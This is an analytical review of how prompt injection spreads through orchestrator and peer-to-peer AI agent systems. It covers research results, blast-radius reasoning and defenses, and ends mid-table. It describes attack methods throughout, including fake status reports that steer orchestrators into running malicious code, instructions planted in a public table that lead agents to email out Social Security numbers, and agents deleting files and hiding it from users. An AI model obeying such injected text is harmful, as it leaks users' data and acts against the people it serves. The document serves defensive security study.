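# How far a prompt injection spreads: orchestrator and peer-to-peer systems of AI agents

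## How AI agents are connected, and what a prompt injection can reach

Prompt injection is an attack in which text read by a large language model leads it to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The damage is limited to a bad answer if the model only answers questions, but it can include a leak of private records or an action that nobody at the company wanted if the model can query a database, send email or run code. Many companies now split work among several such models, which hand each other tasks and results, so hostile text that reaches one model may change what the others do. Researchers disagree about what determines how far the harm spreads: the position of the model that the attacker reaches first, the pattern of connections, or the permissions that each model holds.

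### Agents and injected instructions

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and its own use of tools. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is finished or it needs a person's input. The paper gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system. Besides the model, this takes a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, an environment of files, websites and systems the agent can reach, and tools such as email or the expense software, without which the model could read the receipts but not file them.

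An injection is direct when the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instructions. It is indirect when an outsider places them in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a database entry. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system and the recruiter did nothing unusual. Most of the attacks that matter for multi-agent systems are indirect, because agents spend much of their time reading what strangers wrote.

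David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. On a carelessly built website, an attacker could type fragments of SQL, the language programs use to send commands to a database, into a form field and have the database run them. Parameterized queries fixed this by setting the command beforehand, so the database can't interpret a visitor's input as part of it. Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document, such as a candidate's CV, all reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, or word fragment. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

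Developers do label the parts of that text by source (system, user, tool) and train models to give the labels different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. They trained simple classifiers on that activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. On injected text, however, the classifiers' output followed style, so a passage that came from a tool but sounded like a user was classified as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

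*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be fully prevented in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out full prevention in architectures that enforce a separation. It also does not show how often attacks succeed, and the rate could be very low for a given model. Still, anyone who connects several of today's agents should probably plan for one of them to follow a hostile instruction.

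Researchers usually report how often that happens as an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker fully achieves the stated goal. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a success only if the right private data arrives at the attacker's own email address. A run that sends the data to some other address counts as a failure, even though the outcome is still bad for the company. The paper also reports the expected number of user queries per successful attack, which is total runs divided by successful runs, rounded up. A 2% success rate comes to 50 queries, which is not many for a busy office assistant if each query involves the hostile text.

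### Who may send messages to whom

In an orchestrator system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Naik and colleagues describe this arrangement as popular in industry. The workers usually have their own tools. If all messages pass through the orchestrator, the system is shaped like a star.

A system's topology is the pattern of messages its agents are permitted to send each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) represents it as a set of pairs of agents. In a star, the set contains only the pairs that join the orchestrator to a worker. In a peer-to-peer system, or mesh, it contains every pair of agents. Six agents therefore have five links in a star and fifteen in a full mesh. The paper also defines a hybrid, a star with some added links between workers.

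*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building rules into the software that runs agents, describes two further shapes, the tree and the chain. In a tree, a worker is itself an orchestrator with workers below it, and the depth isn't fixed in advance. In a chain, each agent consumes the output of the one before. Besanson notes that agents in the middle of a chain may not see everything the user originally wanted, so they presumably also have less to compare a strange instruction against. In a peer system, no agent is in charge of the workflow, so there is no natural place to check a rule that applies to the whole of it. Names for these shapes vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "supervisor" for the star and "hierarchical" for the tree.

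Real products mix these shapes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has subagents, which report back to a main agent. It also has an experimental "agent teams" feature, in which a lead assigns tasks but any teammate can message any other by name. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, once a user has switched teams on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, so the user may get a team without asking for one. A star can therefore gain peer links during ordinary work.

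Two open standards cover these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, data sources and applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) introduces its latest version. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to other agents, including those from other vendors and organizations. It reached its first stable version in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

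A diagram of links does not show how much authority a message carries. The important design here is what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the agent-as-tool pattern. The orchestrator calls a worker as it would any other tool and receives the reply as it would a search result, while the worker treats the orchestrator as its user. The usual consequence, described in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), is that workers trust the orchestrator and carry out its instructions without checking them independently.

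Text can therefore gain authority as it moves through the system. Suppose an orchestrator receives a customer's complaint from one worker and copies part of it into a task for another. The orchestrator received the complaint as a tool result, which it should treat as information and never as an instruction. The second worker receives the same words as part of a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and their experiments show that it can defeat agents that are each secure on their own. When a worker replies to the orchestrator, the reply formally counts as data. But the orchestrator is also a language model, with the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured, and it may follow a reply that sounds like an instruction.

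### Blast radius and likelihood

An agent's blast radius is the data an attacker can reach and the actions they can cause after compromising that agent. David C suggests estimating it for a single agent by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

The likelihood of a compromise is separate from the damage it could do. According to Anthropic, a more open environment gives an attacker more entry points, and more tools let the attacker do more after getting in. An agent that can only summarize public web pages is easy to reach but of little use to a thief. An agent that can move money could do great damage, but it is hard to reach if it reads only one finance officer's messages. The expected loss is roughly the likelihood of a compromise multiplied by the damage it would do.

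An attack success rate depends on both the model and the system around it. An attack succeeds only if the agent follows the hostile instruction and the system offers a path from that agent to the attacker's goal. A rate of zero may mean that the model resisted, or only that no agent within reach had the necessary tool. Comparing the success rates of two topologies is informative only if both were tested with the same models, tools and attacks.

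In a system of several agents, an agent can use its own tools and, indirectly, those of any agent that will act on its messages. One way to map this is to draw an arrow from agent *i* to agent *j* whenever *j* will carry out requests from *i*. The blast radius of *i* then covers its own tools and those of every agent that can be reached from *i* by following one or more arrows.

The arrows show which agents obey which others, and a designer can restrict that obedience without cutting the link. Claude Code marks a message between agents as coming from another session rather than from the user. A teammate cannot approve a permission request on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by passing the action to another teammate. But other settings can loosen restrictions. Teammates start with the lead's permission mode, with one exception, and if the user has turned off permission checks for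 the lead, they are off for the whole team.

An agent may also send requests to another agent that has more authority than it does. Besanson explains that a worker's tool checks the worker's credentials without checking who requested the work. If a worker can read all the salary records, any agent whose requests it accepts can in effect read them too, even if the designers never meant that agent to see them.

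### An example with three agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues illustrate their argument with a system of three agents. The orchestrator has no tools, the SQL agent has one tool that reads a database, and the email agent has one tool that sends email. The user talks only to the orchestrator, and the two workers have no link to each other.

The table shows the most an attacker could reach by compromising each agent. It assumes that workers obey any agent allowed to instruct them, and that no other check limits which records the SQL agent can read or which addresses the email agent can write to.

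| Compromised agent | Reach on its own | Added by delegation in the star | Added if workers may instruct each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (no tools) | The user's request, the workers' replies, and the answer that the user sees | Reading the database and sending email | Nothing more |
| SQL agent (reads the database) | The records that its credentials cover, and false replies to the orchestrator | Nothing, unless the orchestrator acts on its reply | Sending email |
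| Email agent (sends email) | Email to any address, containing whatever text the agent already has | Nothing, unless the orchestrator acts on its reply | Reading the database |

The orchestrator has the largest blast radius in the star, even though it has no tools of its own. Stealing records requires both reading them and sending them out, and the designers have given these abilities to different workers. Only the orchestrator can combine them, by asking the SQL agent for the records and then telling the email agent to send them. An inventory that listed only each agent's own tools would make the orchestrator look harmless.

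The orchestrator is also hard to reach directly, because it opens no web pages or files and receives outside text only through its workers. The SQL agent is the most exposed, since outsiders can often get text into a database. Naik and colleagues mention one possible route, a customer complaint that a company's software files automatically. An injection is therefore most likely at the SQL agent but has the largest blast radius at the orchestrator, and the practical question is how easily an attack can get from the SQL agent to the orchestrator's powers. It could do so if the orchestrator follows an instruction in the SQL agent's reply, or through boundary laundering, where the orchestrator passes the hostile text to the email agent without acting on it.

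If the workers can instruct each other, a compromised SQL agent can read the records and directly tell the email agent to send them, without any of this passing through the orchestrator. The worst possible outcome is no worse than before, since the system still has the same two tools, but an attacker can now cause it from any of three agents rather than just one.

A compromised worker would also need to know that another worker exists to target it. Naik and colleagues note that workers in their orchestrator system are unaware of each other, and they expect this to limit what a compromised one can do. Peer systems tend to share this information by design. An A2A agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Claude Code teammates can look up their team's other members in a shared file.

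The result also depends heavily on how the designers divide the tools. If the email agent could read the inbox as well as send from it, as the email worker in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark can, that one agent would read strangers' text, hold private messages and be able to send them out. An attacker who compromised it could steal those messages without involving any other agent, whatever the topology.

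### Four views of what sets the damage

One view is that an attacker can do more harm by controlling the orchestrator than by controlling any worker. Every worker treats the orchestrator as the user, and Naik and colleagues call it a single point of control that must remain reliable. If this view is right, it should hold even where the orchestrator has no tools.

Others would say that one exposed worker is enough for an injection to spread. Workers do most of the reading, so injections arrive through them, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes attacks that start with a low-privilege worker and push instructions upward or sideways. If so, experiments should find that injections often pass through an orchestrator, and that protecting only the orchestrator achieves little.

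*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) focuses mainly on the risk in peer networks, and argues that a single vulnerability can spread through an entire network because A2A requires no central orchestrator. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) also argues that topology, along with routing rules and shared memory, strongly affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. If this view is right, an attack should reach more agents when workers are directly linked than when they are not, even if the models and tools are the same.

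The remaining view is that permissions matter more than topology. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and endorses a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the designer of the three-agent system restricted the email tool to addresses inside the company, the agents could not email the records to an outsider, however they were connected. If this view is right, such restrictions should reduce the damage more than any change in which agents can communicate with each other.

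## The view that the orchestrator is the worst agent to lose

An attacker who controls the orchestrator can direct all the workers' tools, because the workers obey it as they would a user. The orchestrator also holds the user's full request, and Naik and colleagues point out that no other agent has a complete view of the system.

Losing the orchestrator weakens oversight too. A compromised orchestrator can leave a theft out of the final answer it writes for the user, and it can skip a step, such as a compliance check, that would have exposed the problem. The orchestrator can compare a worker's false result with what the other workers found, but in a star no agent can check the orchestrator this way.

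*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) offers some support for this view from systems that were not under attack. It analyzes failures in multi-agent systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, and attributes the systems' fragility mainly to the orchestrator. This suggests that workers rarely correct the orchestrator's bad decisions, although the orchestrator may simply have the hardest job.

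### Hijacking through a false status report

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested whether someone who controls only a web page or a file can redirect a whole team of agents. They tested teams built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Within AutoGen, they compared three ways of choosing which agent acts next. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round Robin runs the agents in a fixed order, so no orchestrator chooses. The AutoGen teams included agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run code.

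The attack exploits the way an orchestrator decides what to do next. Workers send back content, such as the text of a page, and status information, such as an error message or a progress report. The orchestrator uses the status information to choose the next agent, but both arrive as text. The attacker's page imitates a status report, describing a failure that never happened and a step that would supposedly fix it. The worker passes this on as the result of its work, and the orchestrator, which is supposed to recover from errors, assigns the step to the agent that can run code. Security researchers call a program in the worker's position a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

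In the main experiment, the attacker tried to run a program that hands over control of the user's computer. The researchers altered the code-running agent so that it recorded the attempt and stopped. They ran each combination of settings ten times. The table gives the success rates by model, with the rate for three previously published injection templates in the last column.

| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection |
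|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | No result |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | No result | No result | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

The paper summarizes these results as average success rates of 45% to 64%, but the AutoGen rows average 67% to 77%. The lower averages match the paper's results for another version of the attack, which used a local file, so the two sets appear to have been swapped. The attack often worked, whichever averages are correct.

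Ordinary injection failed because it asks the agent that reads it to do something harmful. That agent may lack the tool, and its model may recognize the request. When the researchers asked outright for the same malicious action, GPT-4o never carried it out and GPT-4o mini did so in 6% of runs. The hijacking attack presents the action as the next step in the user's own task, so no agent has to agree to anything that looks like an attack. (The contrast is weaker for the Gemini models, which complied with the direct request in roughly 40% of runs.)

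The attack did not always end when one worker refused, either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a note warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and added warnings, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the agent to run the code.

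One comparison in Crew AI tested the orchestrator's effect by varying its model separately from the workers' model. With a malicious local file, the attack succeeded in 68% to 70% of runs when GPT-4o was the orchestrator and in 30% to 48% when GPT-4o mini was, whichever model ran the workers. The more capable orchestrator was apparently better at carrying out the attacker's plan. The pattern was less clear with a malicious web page, where the success rates were 30% and 62% for GPT-4o and 17% and 43% for GPT-4o mini.

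The Round Robin result counts against the view that the orchestrator is the worst agent to lose. That team had no orchestrator, and for most models the attack worked at least as well there as in the other AutoGen teams. Agents in all the tested systems could see part of the others' history, so the false report could reach the code-running agent without any agent choosing to send it there. A worker's report can therefore lead to an action through a shared history as well as through an orchestrator's decisions.

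### Newer models and a defense for the plan

The models in that study are now old. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack could spread from a worker to the orchestrator on three recent models. They wrote 14 tasks in which the orchestrator has to change its plan partway through, for example because the usual document reader is broken. They paired these with 14 attacker goals and made the file-reading worker malicious in every attack run. Against Magentic-One with no added defense, the attacker succeeded in 65% of 820 runs on gpt-5.6-sol, 52% on gpt-5.6-terra and 50% on deepseek-v4-pro.

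The overall rate gives the same weight to mild goals, such as having a subtask moved to a different agent, as to severe ones. Two of the severe goals were getting another agent to run a program that sends the user's files to an outside address and getting one to delete part of a database. On gpt-5.6-sol, the malicious worker achieved the first in 83% of the relevant runs and the second in all of the relevant runs.

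These figures also come from runs in which the attacker already controlled a worker that repeated the hostile instruction in every reply. They therefore leave out the chance that an injection takes over the worker. Magentic-One broadcasts each reply to the rest of the team, so in some runs another worker may have acted on the instruction directly.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who controls only web pages. One of its attacks gets the agents to reveal their roles, then uses those roles to make them hand a task back and forth until the job fails. The attack has no effect on a single agent, but against teams it succeeded in 80% of runs on average across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected it in 92% of runs. A stalled task and wasted computation are much less harmful than a data leak. But the attack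 depends on knowing who is on the team, and in a well-separated star only the orchestrator has that knowledge.

Triedman and Jha, with two colleagues, later built a defense called ControlValve, which Mallick and colleagues tested alongside their own. Before any worker reports back, ControlValve uses the user's task to set rules for which agents may act, in what order, and what instructions each may receive. It then blocks any call that breaks these rules. On gpt-5.6-sol, this reduced successful attacks from 65% to 30%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 91% to 54%, because the rules often blocked steps that became necessary only after work had started. On gpt-5.6-terra, successful attacks fell from 52% to 20%, and completed tasks from 79% to 34%.

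An orchestrator can also do harm by stopping early or leaving out an agent, and ControlValve often failed to prevent this. On gpt-5.6-sol, it limited attempts to run malicious programs to a success rate of at most 1%. But the malicious worker still persuaded the orchestrator to finish early with a wrong answer in 59% of runs, and to leave out an agent that the task needed in 80%. ControlValve checks the instructions that the orchestrator sends, so it has nothing to check when the orchestrator sends none. If the missing agent were a reviewer or a fraud check, leaving it out could be as harmful as a bad command.

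### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026) claim directly, in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, that attacks through the orchestrator do the most harm. They built a system for analyzing financial documents, with an orchestrator and five workers that retrieve documents, run calculations, analyze data, check compliance and write the output. They tried 14 routes of attack 50 times each, and counted an attempt as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

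| Type of attack | Routes | Success with prompt-based guardrails only | Success with all four defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the user's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Indirect, through tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Between agents, through messages | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Through the orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The last row covers attacks that make the orchestrator send work to the wrong agent, corrupt the way it combines results, or keep it from ending a compromised job. Paul and Nandy conclude that these attacks have the greatest impact per success, because they make the whole system fail when one agent is compromised.

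The paper does not measure that impact, however. Its test records whether an agent stepped outside its role, so a trivial breach and a disastrous one each count as one success. It reports no amount of data leaked or money lost for any route. Instead, the paper assumes the greater impact by defining the category as attacks that amplify a local compromise into a system-wide failure. The conclusion is plausible and follows from the orchestrator's position, but the experiment adds no evidence for it.

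Attacks on the orchestrator were less likely to succeed than attacks on a single worker. Eight of the 14 routes target the orchestrator alone, and they succeeded in 24% of attempts on average. The three that target a single worker through a document, an API response or a tool's output succeeded in 43%. An attack through the orchestrator's coordination, at 28%, would have to do about one and a half times as much damage per success as an attack through tool outputs, at 43%, to cause the same expected loss. It could easily do that if the orchestrator can combine the powers of five workers, but it may not if one worker already holds both the private data and a way to send it out.

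All these rates are probably somewhat high for current systems. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported only the highest of the three rates for each route. When an attack failed, they also revised it until it got past the guardrails.

Their four defenses work outside the agents' prompts:

- Every message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its provenance. This reduced attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%.
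- A filter at each agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and looks for instructions inside data. This reduced attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%.
- Each agent can use only the tools that its role requires, and the infrastructure enforces the limit. No agent in the tests then managed to use a tool outside its role.
- A separate monitor watches for unusual patterns of messages. This reduced attacks through the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 4.5%.

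The paper reports that the combination reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the table above, weighted by the number of routes, come to 3.2%, so one of the published figures must be wrong, though the drop is large either way. A more serious doubt is that a signature establishes only which agent sent a message, and an agent that has followed an injection still signs its messages correctly. It is hard to see how signing would stop a compromised worker from putting instructions in its own output, which is one of the routes it is meant to block. The provenance record may have blocked that route, but the paper gives no separate result for it. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defenses could design new attacks.

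One of these results supports the orchestrator view. When Paul and Nandy applied only the limits on tools, 16% of attacks through the orchestrator's coordination still succeeded. Limiting what each agent can do does not stop an orchestrator from assigning the wrong task to an agent that is allowed to do it.

### Errors planted at the hub and at a worker

A proper comparison of positions would put the same hostile content first in the orchestrator and then in a worker, and change nothing else. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this, although they planted an error rather than an attack. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They gave it either to the agent at the center of a star (the hub) or to one of the workers (a leaf), and recorded how far the team adopted it.

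| Framework | Infection rate, error planted at the hub | Infection rate, error planted at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew AI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

The paper explains the gap with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the false claim by round *t*. In each round, a neighbor that has adopted the claim passes it on with probability *β*, and an agent that has adopted it drops it with probability *δ*:

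*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The product runs over the agents whose messages *i* reads. While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* is the spectral radius of the network's adjacency matrix, a number computed from the pattern of links. An error spreads fastest from the agent with the most weight in the eigenvector corresponding to *ρ*, which in a star is the hub.

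This explains the direction of the result better than its size. In a star with *m* workers, *ρ* equals √*m*, and the hub has √*m* times the weight of a worker. Each team in these tests had one hub and three workers, which gives a ratio of about 1.7, far below the measured 6 and 10. The comparison is rough, because the weight describes early growth and the measurements describe the end of the run. In the model, though, a claim also passes equally easily in both directions, and the large gap more likely arises because workers accept what the hub tells them much more readily than the hub accepts what they report. If so, the hub's authority matters more than its number of links.

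The low rates for workers should also be interpreted with care. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate is the share of agents that adopted the claim. If it means the same here, one infected agent in a team of four would already give 25%. A rate of 9.7% would then mean that the worker with the planted error often failed to repeat it, perhaps because the supervisor never called on that worker.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about prompt injection is how Xie and colleagues introduced the error. They wrote it into the chosen agent's system instructions, which carry the developer's authority. A real injection would reach an orchestrator in a worker's report, and would first have to overcome any resistance the model has to instructions from that source. The experiment skips this step, so it doesn't measure how likely an orchestrator is to be compromised. Another limitation is that it measured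 the spread of a false belief, whereas most attackers want an agent to use a tool.

The same paper also includes attacks that arrive as ordinary messages, but it reports the results by framework and does not compare the hub with a leaf. A false claim disguised as a company policy or a security warning corrupted the final result in 98% to 100% of LangGraph runs and 32% to 52% of Crew AI runs. Both systems are stars, so factors other than the system's shape evidently have a large effect on the result.

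Xie and colleagues' worker results seem to conflict with those of Mallick and colleagues, whose malicious worker usually succeeded. The results probably differ because the workers sent different kinds of message. An outdated notice gives an orchestrator no particular reason to act, while Mallick and colleagues' worker told the orchestrator what to do next. An orchestrator may therefore contain workers' accidental errors fairly well and still be easy for a hostile worker to steer.

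### Orchestrators that have no tools or read no reports

Critics of this view can reply that designers can keep the orchestrator away from hostile text. Removing its tools is only a partial solution. This makes it harder for such text to reach the orchestrator, but the orchestrator can still direct its workers' tools, as in the three-agent example.

A stricter design keeps the workers' text away from the part of the orchestrator that plans. The single-agent defense CaMeL makes its plan from trusted input alone, and Kaer, Mallick and colleagues' system extends the idea to plans that have to change. A worker that fails at its subtask picks a reason from a fixed list, such as a missing file or a refused connection. The planner receives only that reason and none of the worker's text. It can repair the plan with seven operations, which include retrying a step, giving a step to another agent and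 adding a new step. Ordinary software then checks the new plan against the permissions the user granted.

Mallick and colleagues also ran a version of Kaer in which the planner reads the failed worker's free-text explanation. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the difference in their results is due to letting the planner read that explanation.

| Model | Successful attacks, planner reads explanations | Successful attacks, planner sees only the fixed reasons |
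|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 24% | 8% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 24% | 12% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 28% | 20% |

On gpt-5.6-sol, about two thirds of the successful attacks depended on the planner reading what a worker wrote. This supports the view that the orchestrator is the worst agent to lose, because protecting that one component prevents a lot of harm. It also shows that designers can choose how exposed the orchestrator is.

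With this design, Kaer completed 64% of ordinary tasks on gpt-5.6-sol, compared with 91% for the undefended system, mostly because its planner could not learn details such as the location of a missing figure. Kaer was also worse at noticing when a malicious worker skipped its work and reported success. That attack succeeded in 34% of runs against Kaer and never against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply.

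Most of the remaining attacks bypassed the planner. The malicious worker reported success and put its instruction in the output, the orchestrator forwarded the output to the next worker as planned, and that worker followed the instruction with its own tools. This is close to what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering, and it can work without the orchestrator making a bad decision. Mallick and colleagues reduced it by having a model check each output before the orchestrator accepted it. When the malicious worker always reported success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from 87% to 97% on both GPT models.

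Workers can also do damage on their own. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for a summary of a local web page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first worker deleted the file and returned the summary. A second worker, assigned to verify the first one's work, opened the same page and followed the same instruction. The orchestrator accepted both reports and gave the user a summary that did not mention the deletion. The attacker did not need to control the orchestrator, because it failed to catch what the workers had done. This is a single case, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

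The view therefore holds up as a claim about how much damage an attacker can do after compromising an agent. If the workers obey the orchestrator and their tools are dangerous only in combination, no other single agent in a star lets an attacker do as much. The view is weak as a claim about where attacks succeed most often, since Paul and Nandy's attacks worked better on the workers that read outside content. It is also much weaker where one worker can do the worst thing alone, as an email agent can if it both reads the inbox and sends email.

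## The view that one exposed worker is enough

In most systems, the workers read the web pages and database records, so they encounter hostile text first. Paul and Nandy had more success attacking workers than attacking the orchestrator. The orchestrator usually can't see what a worker has read, so it has to rely on the worker's account. If it acts on that account, an attacker who reaches one worker can also use the others.

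However, designers also use workers as a defense. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a subagent can read untrusted content and return structured facts, so that the raw text never reaches the main agent. The same article warns that this gives injections a new route to the main agent if it trusts a subagent's output more than an ordinary tool result.

The main objection to this view is that a worker in a star doesn't know which other agents exist. Naik and colleagues expect this to limit the harm the worker can do, but they also present an attack, OMNI-LEAK, that gets around this limit.

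### Stealing private records through a public table

OMNI-LEAK tests a small assistant that answers questions about a company's employees. The user talks to an orchestrator, which can call two workers. An SQL agent turns a question into a database query, runs it and answers in plain language. A notification agent writes emails and can send them to any address.

The database has a public table, which lists things like each employee's department, and a private table with their Social Security numbers. When someone without the right privileges is using the assistant, the SQL agent can't read the private table or find out that it exists. This stops the obvious attack, in which a junior employee talks the agent into looking up the numbers.

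The attacker therefore leaves an instruction in the public table. Naik and colleagues don't specify how it gets there, but an entry-level employee who can add records could do it. Later, a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The SQL agent reads the public table to answer, finds the instruction and follows it. It can now read the Social Security numbers because the user is allowed to see them. It returns them to the orchestrator with a request to send them on. The orchestrator passes this to the notification agent, which emails the numbers out.

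No step in this sequence breaks the access rules, because the privileged user may read the private table and the agent is acting for that user. The rules check who is using the assistant, but they can't distinguish that person's request from an instruction planted in the public table. Because they only control who may read private data, they don't stop an attacker from writing text that a privileged user's agent will read. This kind of access control still makes a theft less likely, since only some people's questions can trigger it. It does little to limit how much is stolen, because the attacker gets whatever the triggering user could see, and the users with the most access are the most valuable to reach.

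Hiding the workers from one another doesn't help much either if the orchestrator acts on what they report. The SQL agent needs no information about the notification agent. It only has to pass on a request to send something, and the orchestrator can route that request to the right worker.

The paper's formal appendix describes a slightly different sequence, in which the hostile text misleads the orchestrator, which then orders the private query. Both sequences start with the SQL agent reading the public table and end with the same email. The paper does not report how often each occurred.

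### Results for five models

Naik and colleagues wrote ten injections, each in two versions: one where the attacker knows the layout of the database, including the name of the private table, and a harder but more realistic one where the attacker doesn't. They tried each version with five harmless questions about departments and three sizes of database (5, 20 and 100 rows per table), and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 runs per model.

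Their main measure, *E*, is the expected number of user queries per successful attack (total runs divided by successful runs, rounded up). A lower *E* means a more vulnerable system, and *E* is infinite if no attack succeeds. If each query independently has a probability *p* of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *E* queries, that probability is about 63%, or more when *E* is small.

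The table shows the range of *E* across the three database sizes, with the same model running all three agents.

| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 for the smallest database, otherwise no success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

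(The captions of the paper's main results mention only the SQL agent, but the figures match the appendix's results for the system with both workers. For GPT-4.1 mini, the appendix gives 13 in one place where the main results give 9. The paper's breakdown by type of injection is consistent only with 9.)

The paper concludes that every model except Claude Sonnet 4 is vulnerable, but o4-mini counts as vulnerable only because the attack succeeded once in 3,000 runs. The attack never succeeded in 3,000 runs against Claude Sonnet 4, which often identified the injected text as suspicious, ignored it and answered the user's question. The true success rate of these ten injections against that model is therefore probably below about 0.1%. An attacker who wrote new injections specifically for it might do better.

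The size of the database had no consistent effect on how often the attack succeeded. But a successful attack took all the Social Security numbers, 5 from the smallest database and 100 from the largest, so the damage grew with the amount of data the SQL agent could read.

Many attacks that leaked nothing still interfered with the assistant's work. GPT-4.1 answered 92% to 100% of the harmless questions correctly when the database contained no injection, and 62% to 78% when it contained one. Users might notice that something is wrong, particularly with larger databases, where accuracy usually dropped more.

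### How long a company would have

Naik and colleagues warn that a low success rate can be misleading. In their example, a rate of 1 in 500 could lead to a leak within five days at a company with 100 people. They don't state how often people use the assistant, but the example works if each person makes one query a day, for a total of 500 queries in five days. With that much use, the probability of a leak is about 63% by the fifth day and takes 15 days to reach 95%.

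The example also assumes that every user has access to the private table and that every query leads the SQL agent to the hostile record. The experiment was roughly like this, since all five questions were about departments and the injection was in the department field. A real company's exposure could be much lower. If only 10 of the 100 people had access to the table, and one in five of their queries touched the hostile record, there would be two relevant queries a day, and it would take 250 days to reach 500.

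A weaker model could leak the data much sooner. If an attack succeeds once in six queries, as it did with GPT-4.1 mini in some of the tests, the company in the original example would expect a leak about half an hour into an eight-hour day. The 1-in-500 rate is uncertain, because it matches only one result in the main setup, o4-mini's single success. o4-mini's true rate could be several times higher or lower.

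### A weak worker under a strong orchestrator

If the exposed worker matters most, a resistant model should help more as a worker than as the orchestrator. Naik and colleagues tested this by combining their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable one, GPT-4.1 mini. The last column below converts their figures into success rates, assuming 500 runs per figure, as in the main experiment. Some rates are ranges because the published figures are rounded.

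| Orchestrator | Workers | *E*, attacker knows the layout | *E*, attacker doesn't know it | Overall success rate |
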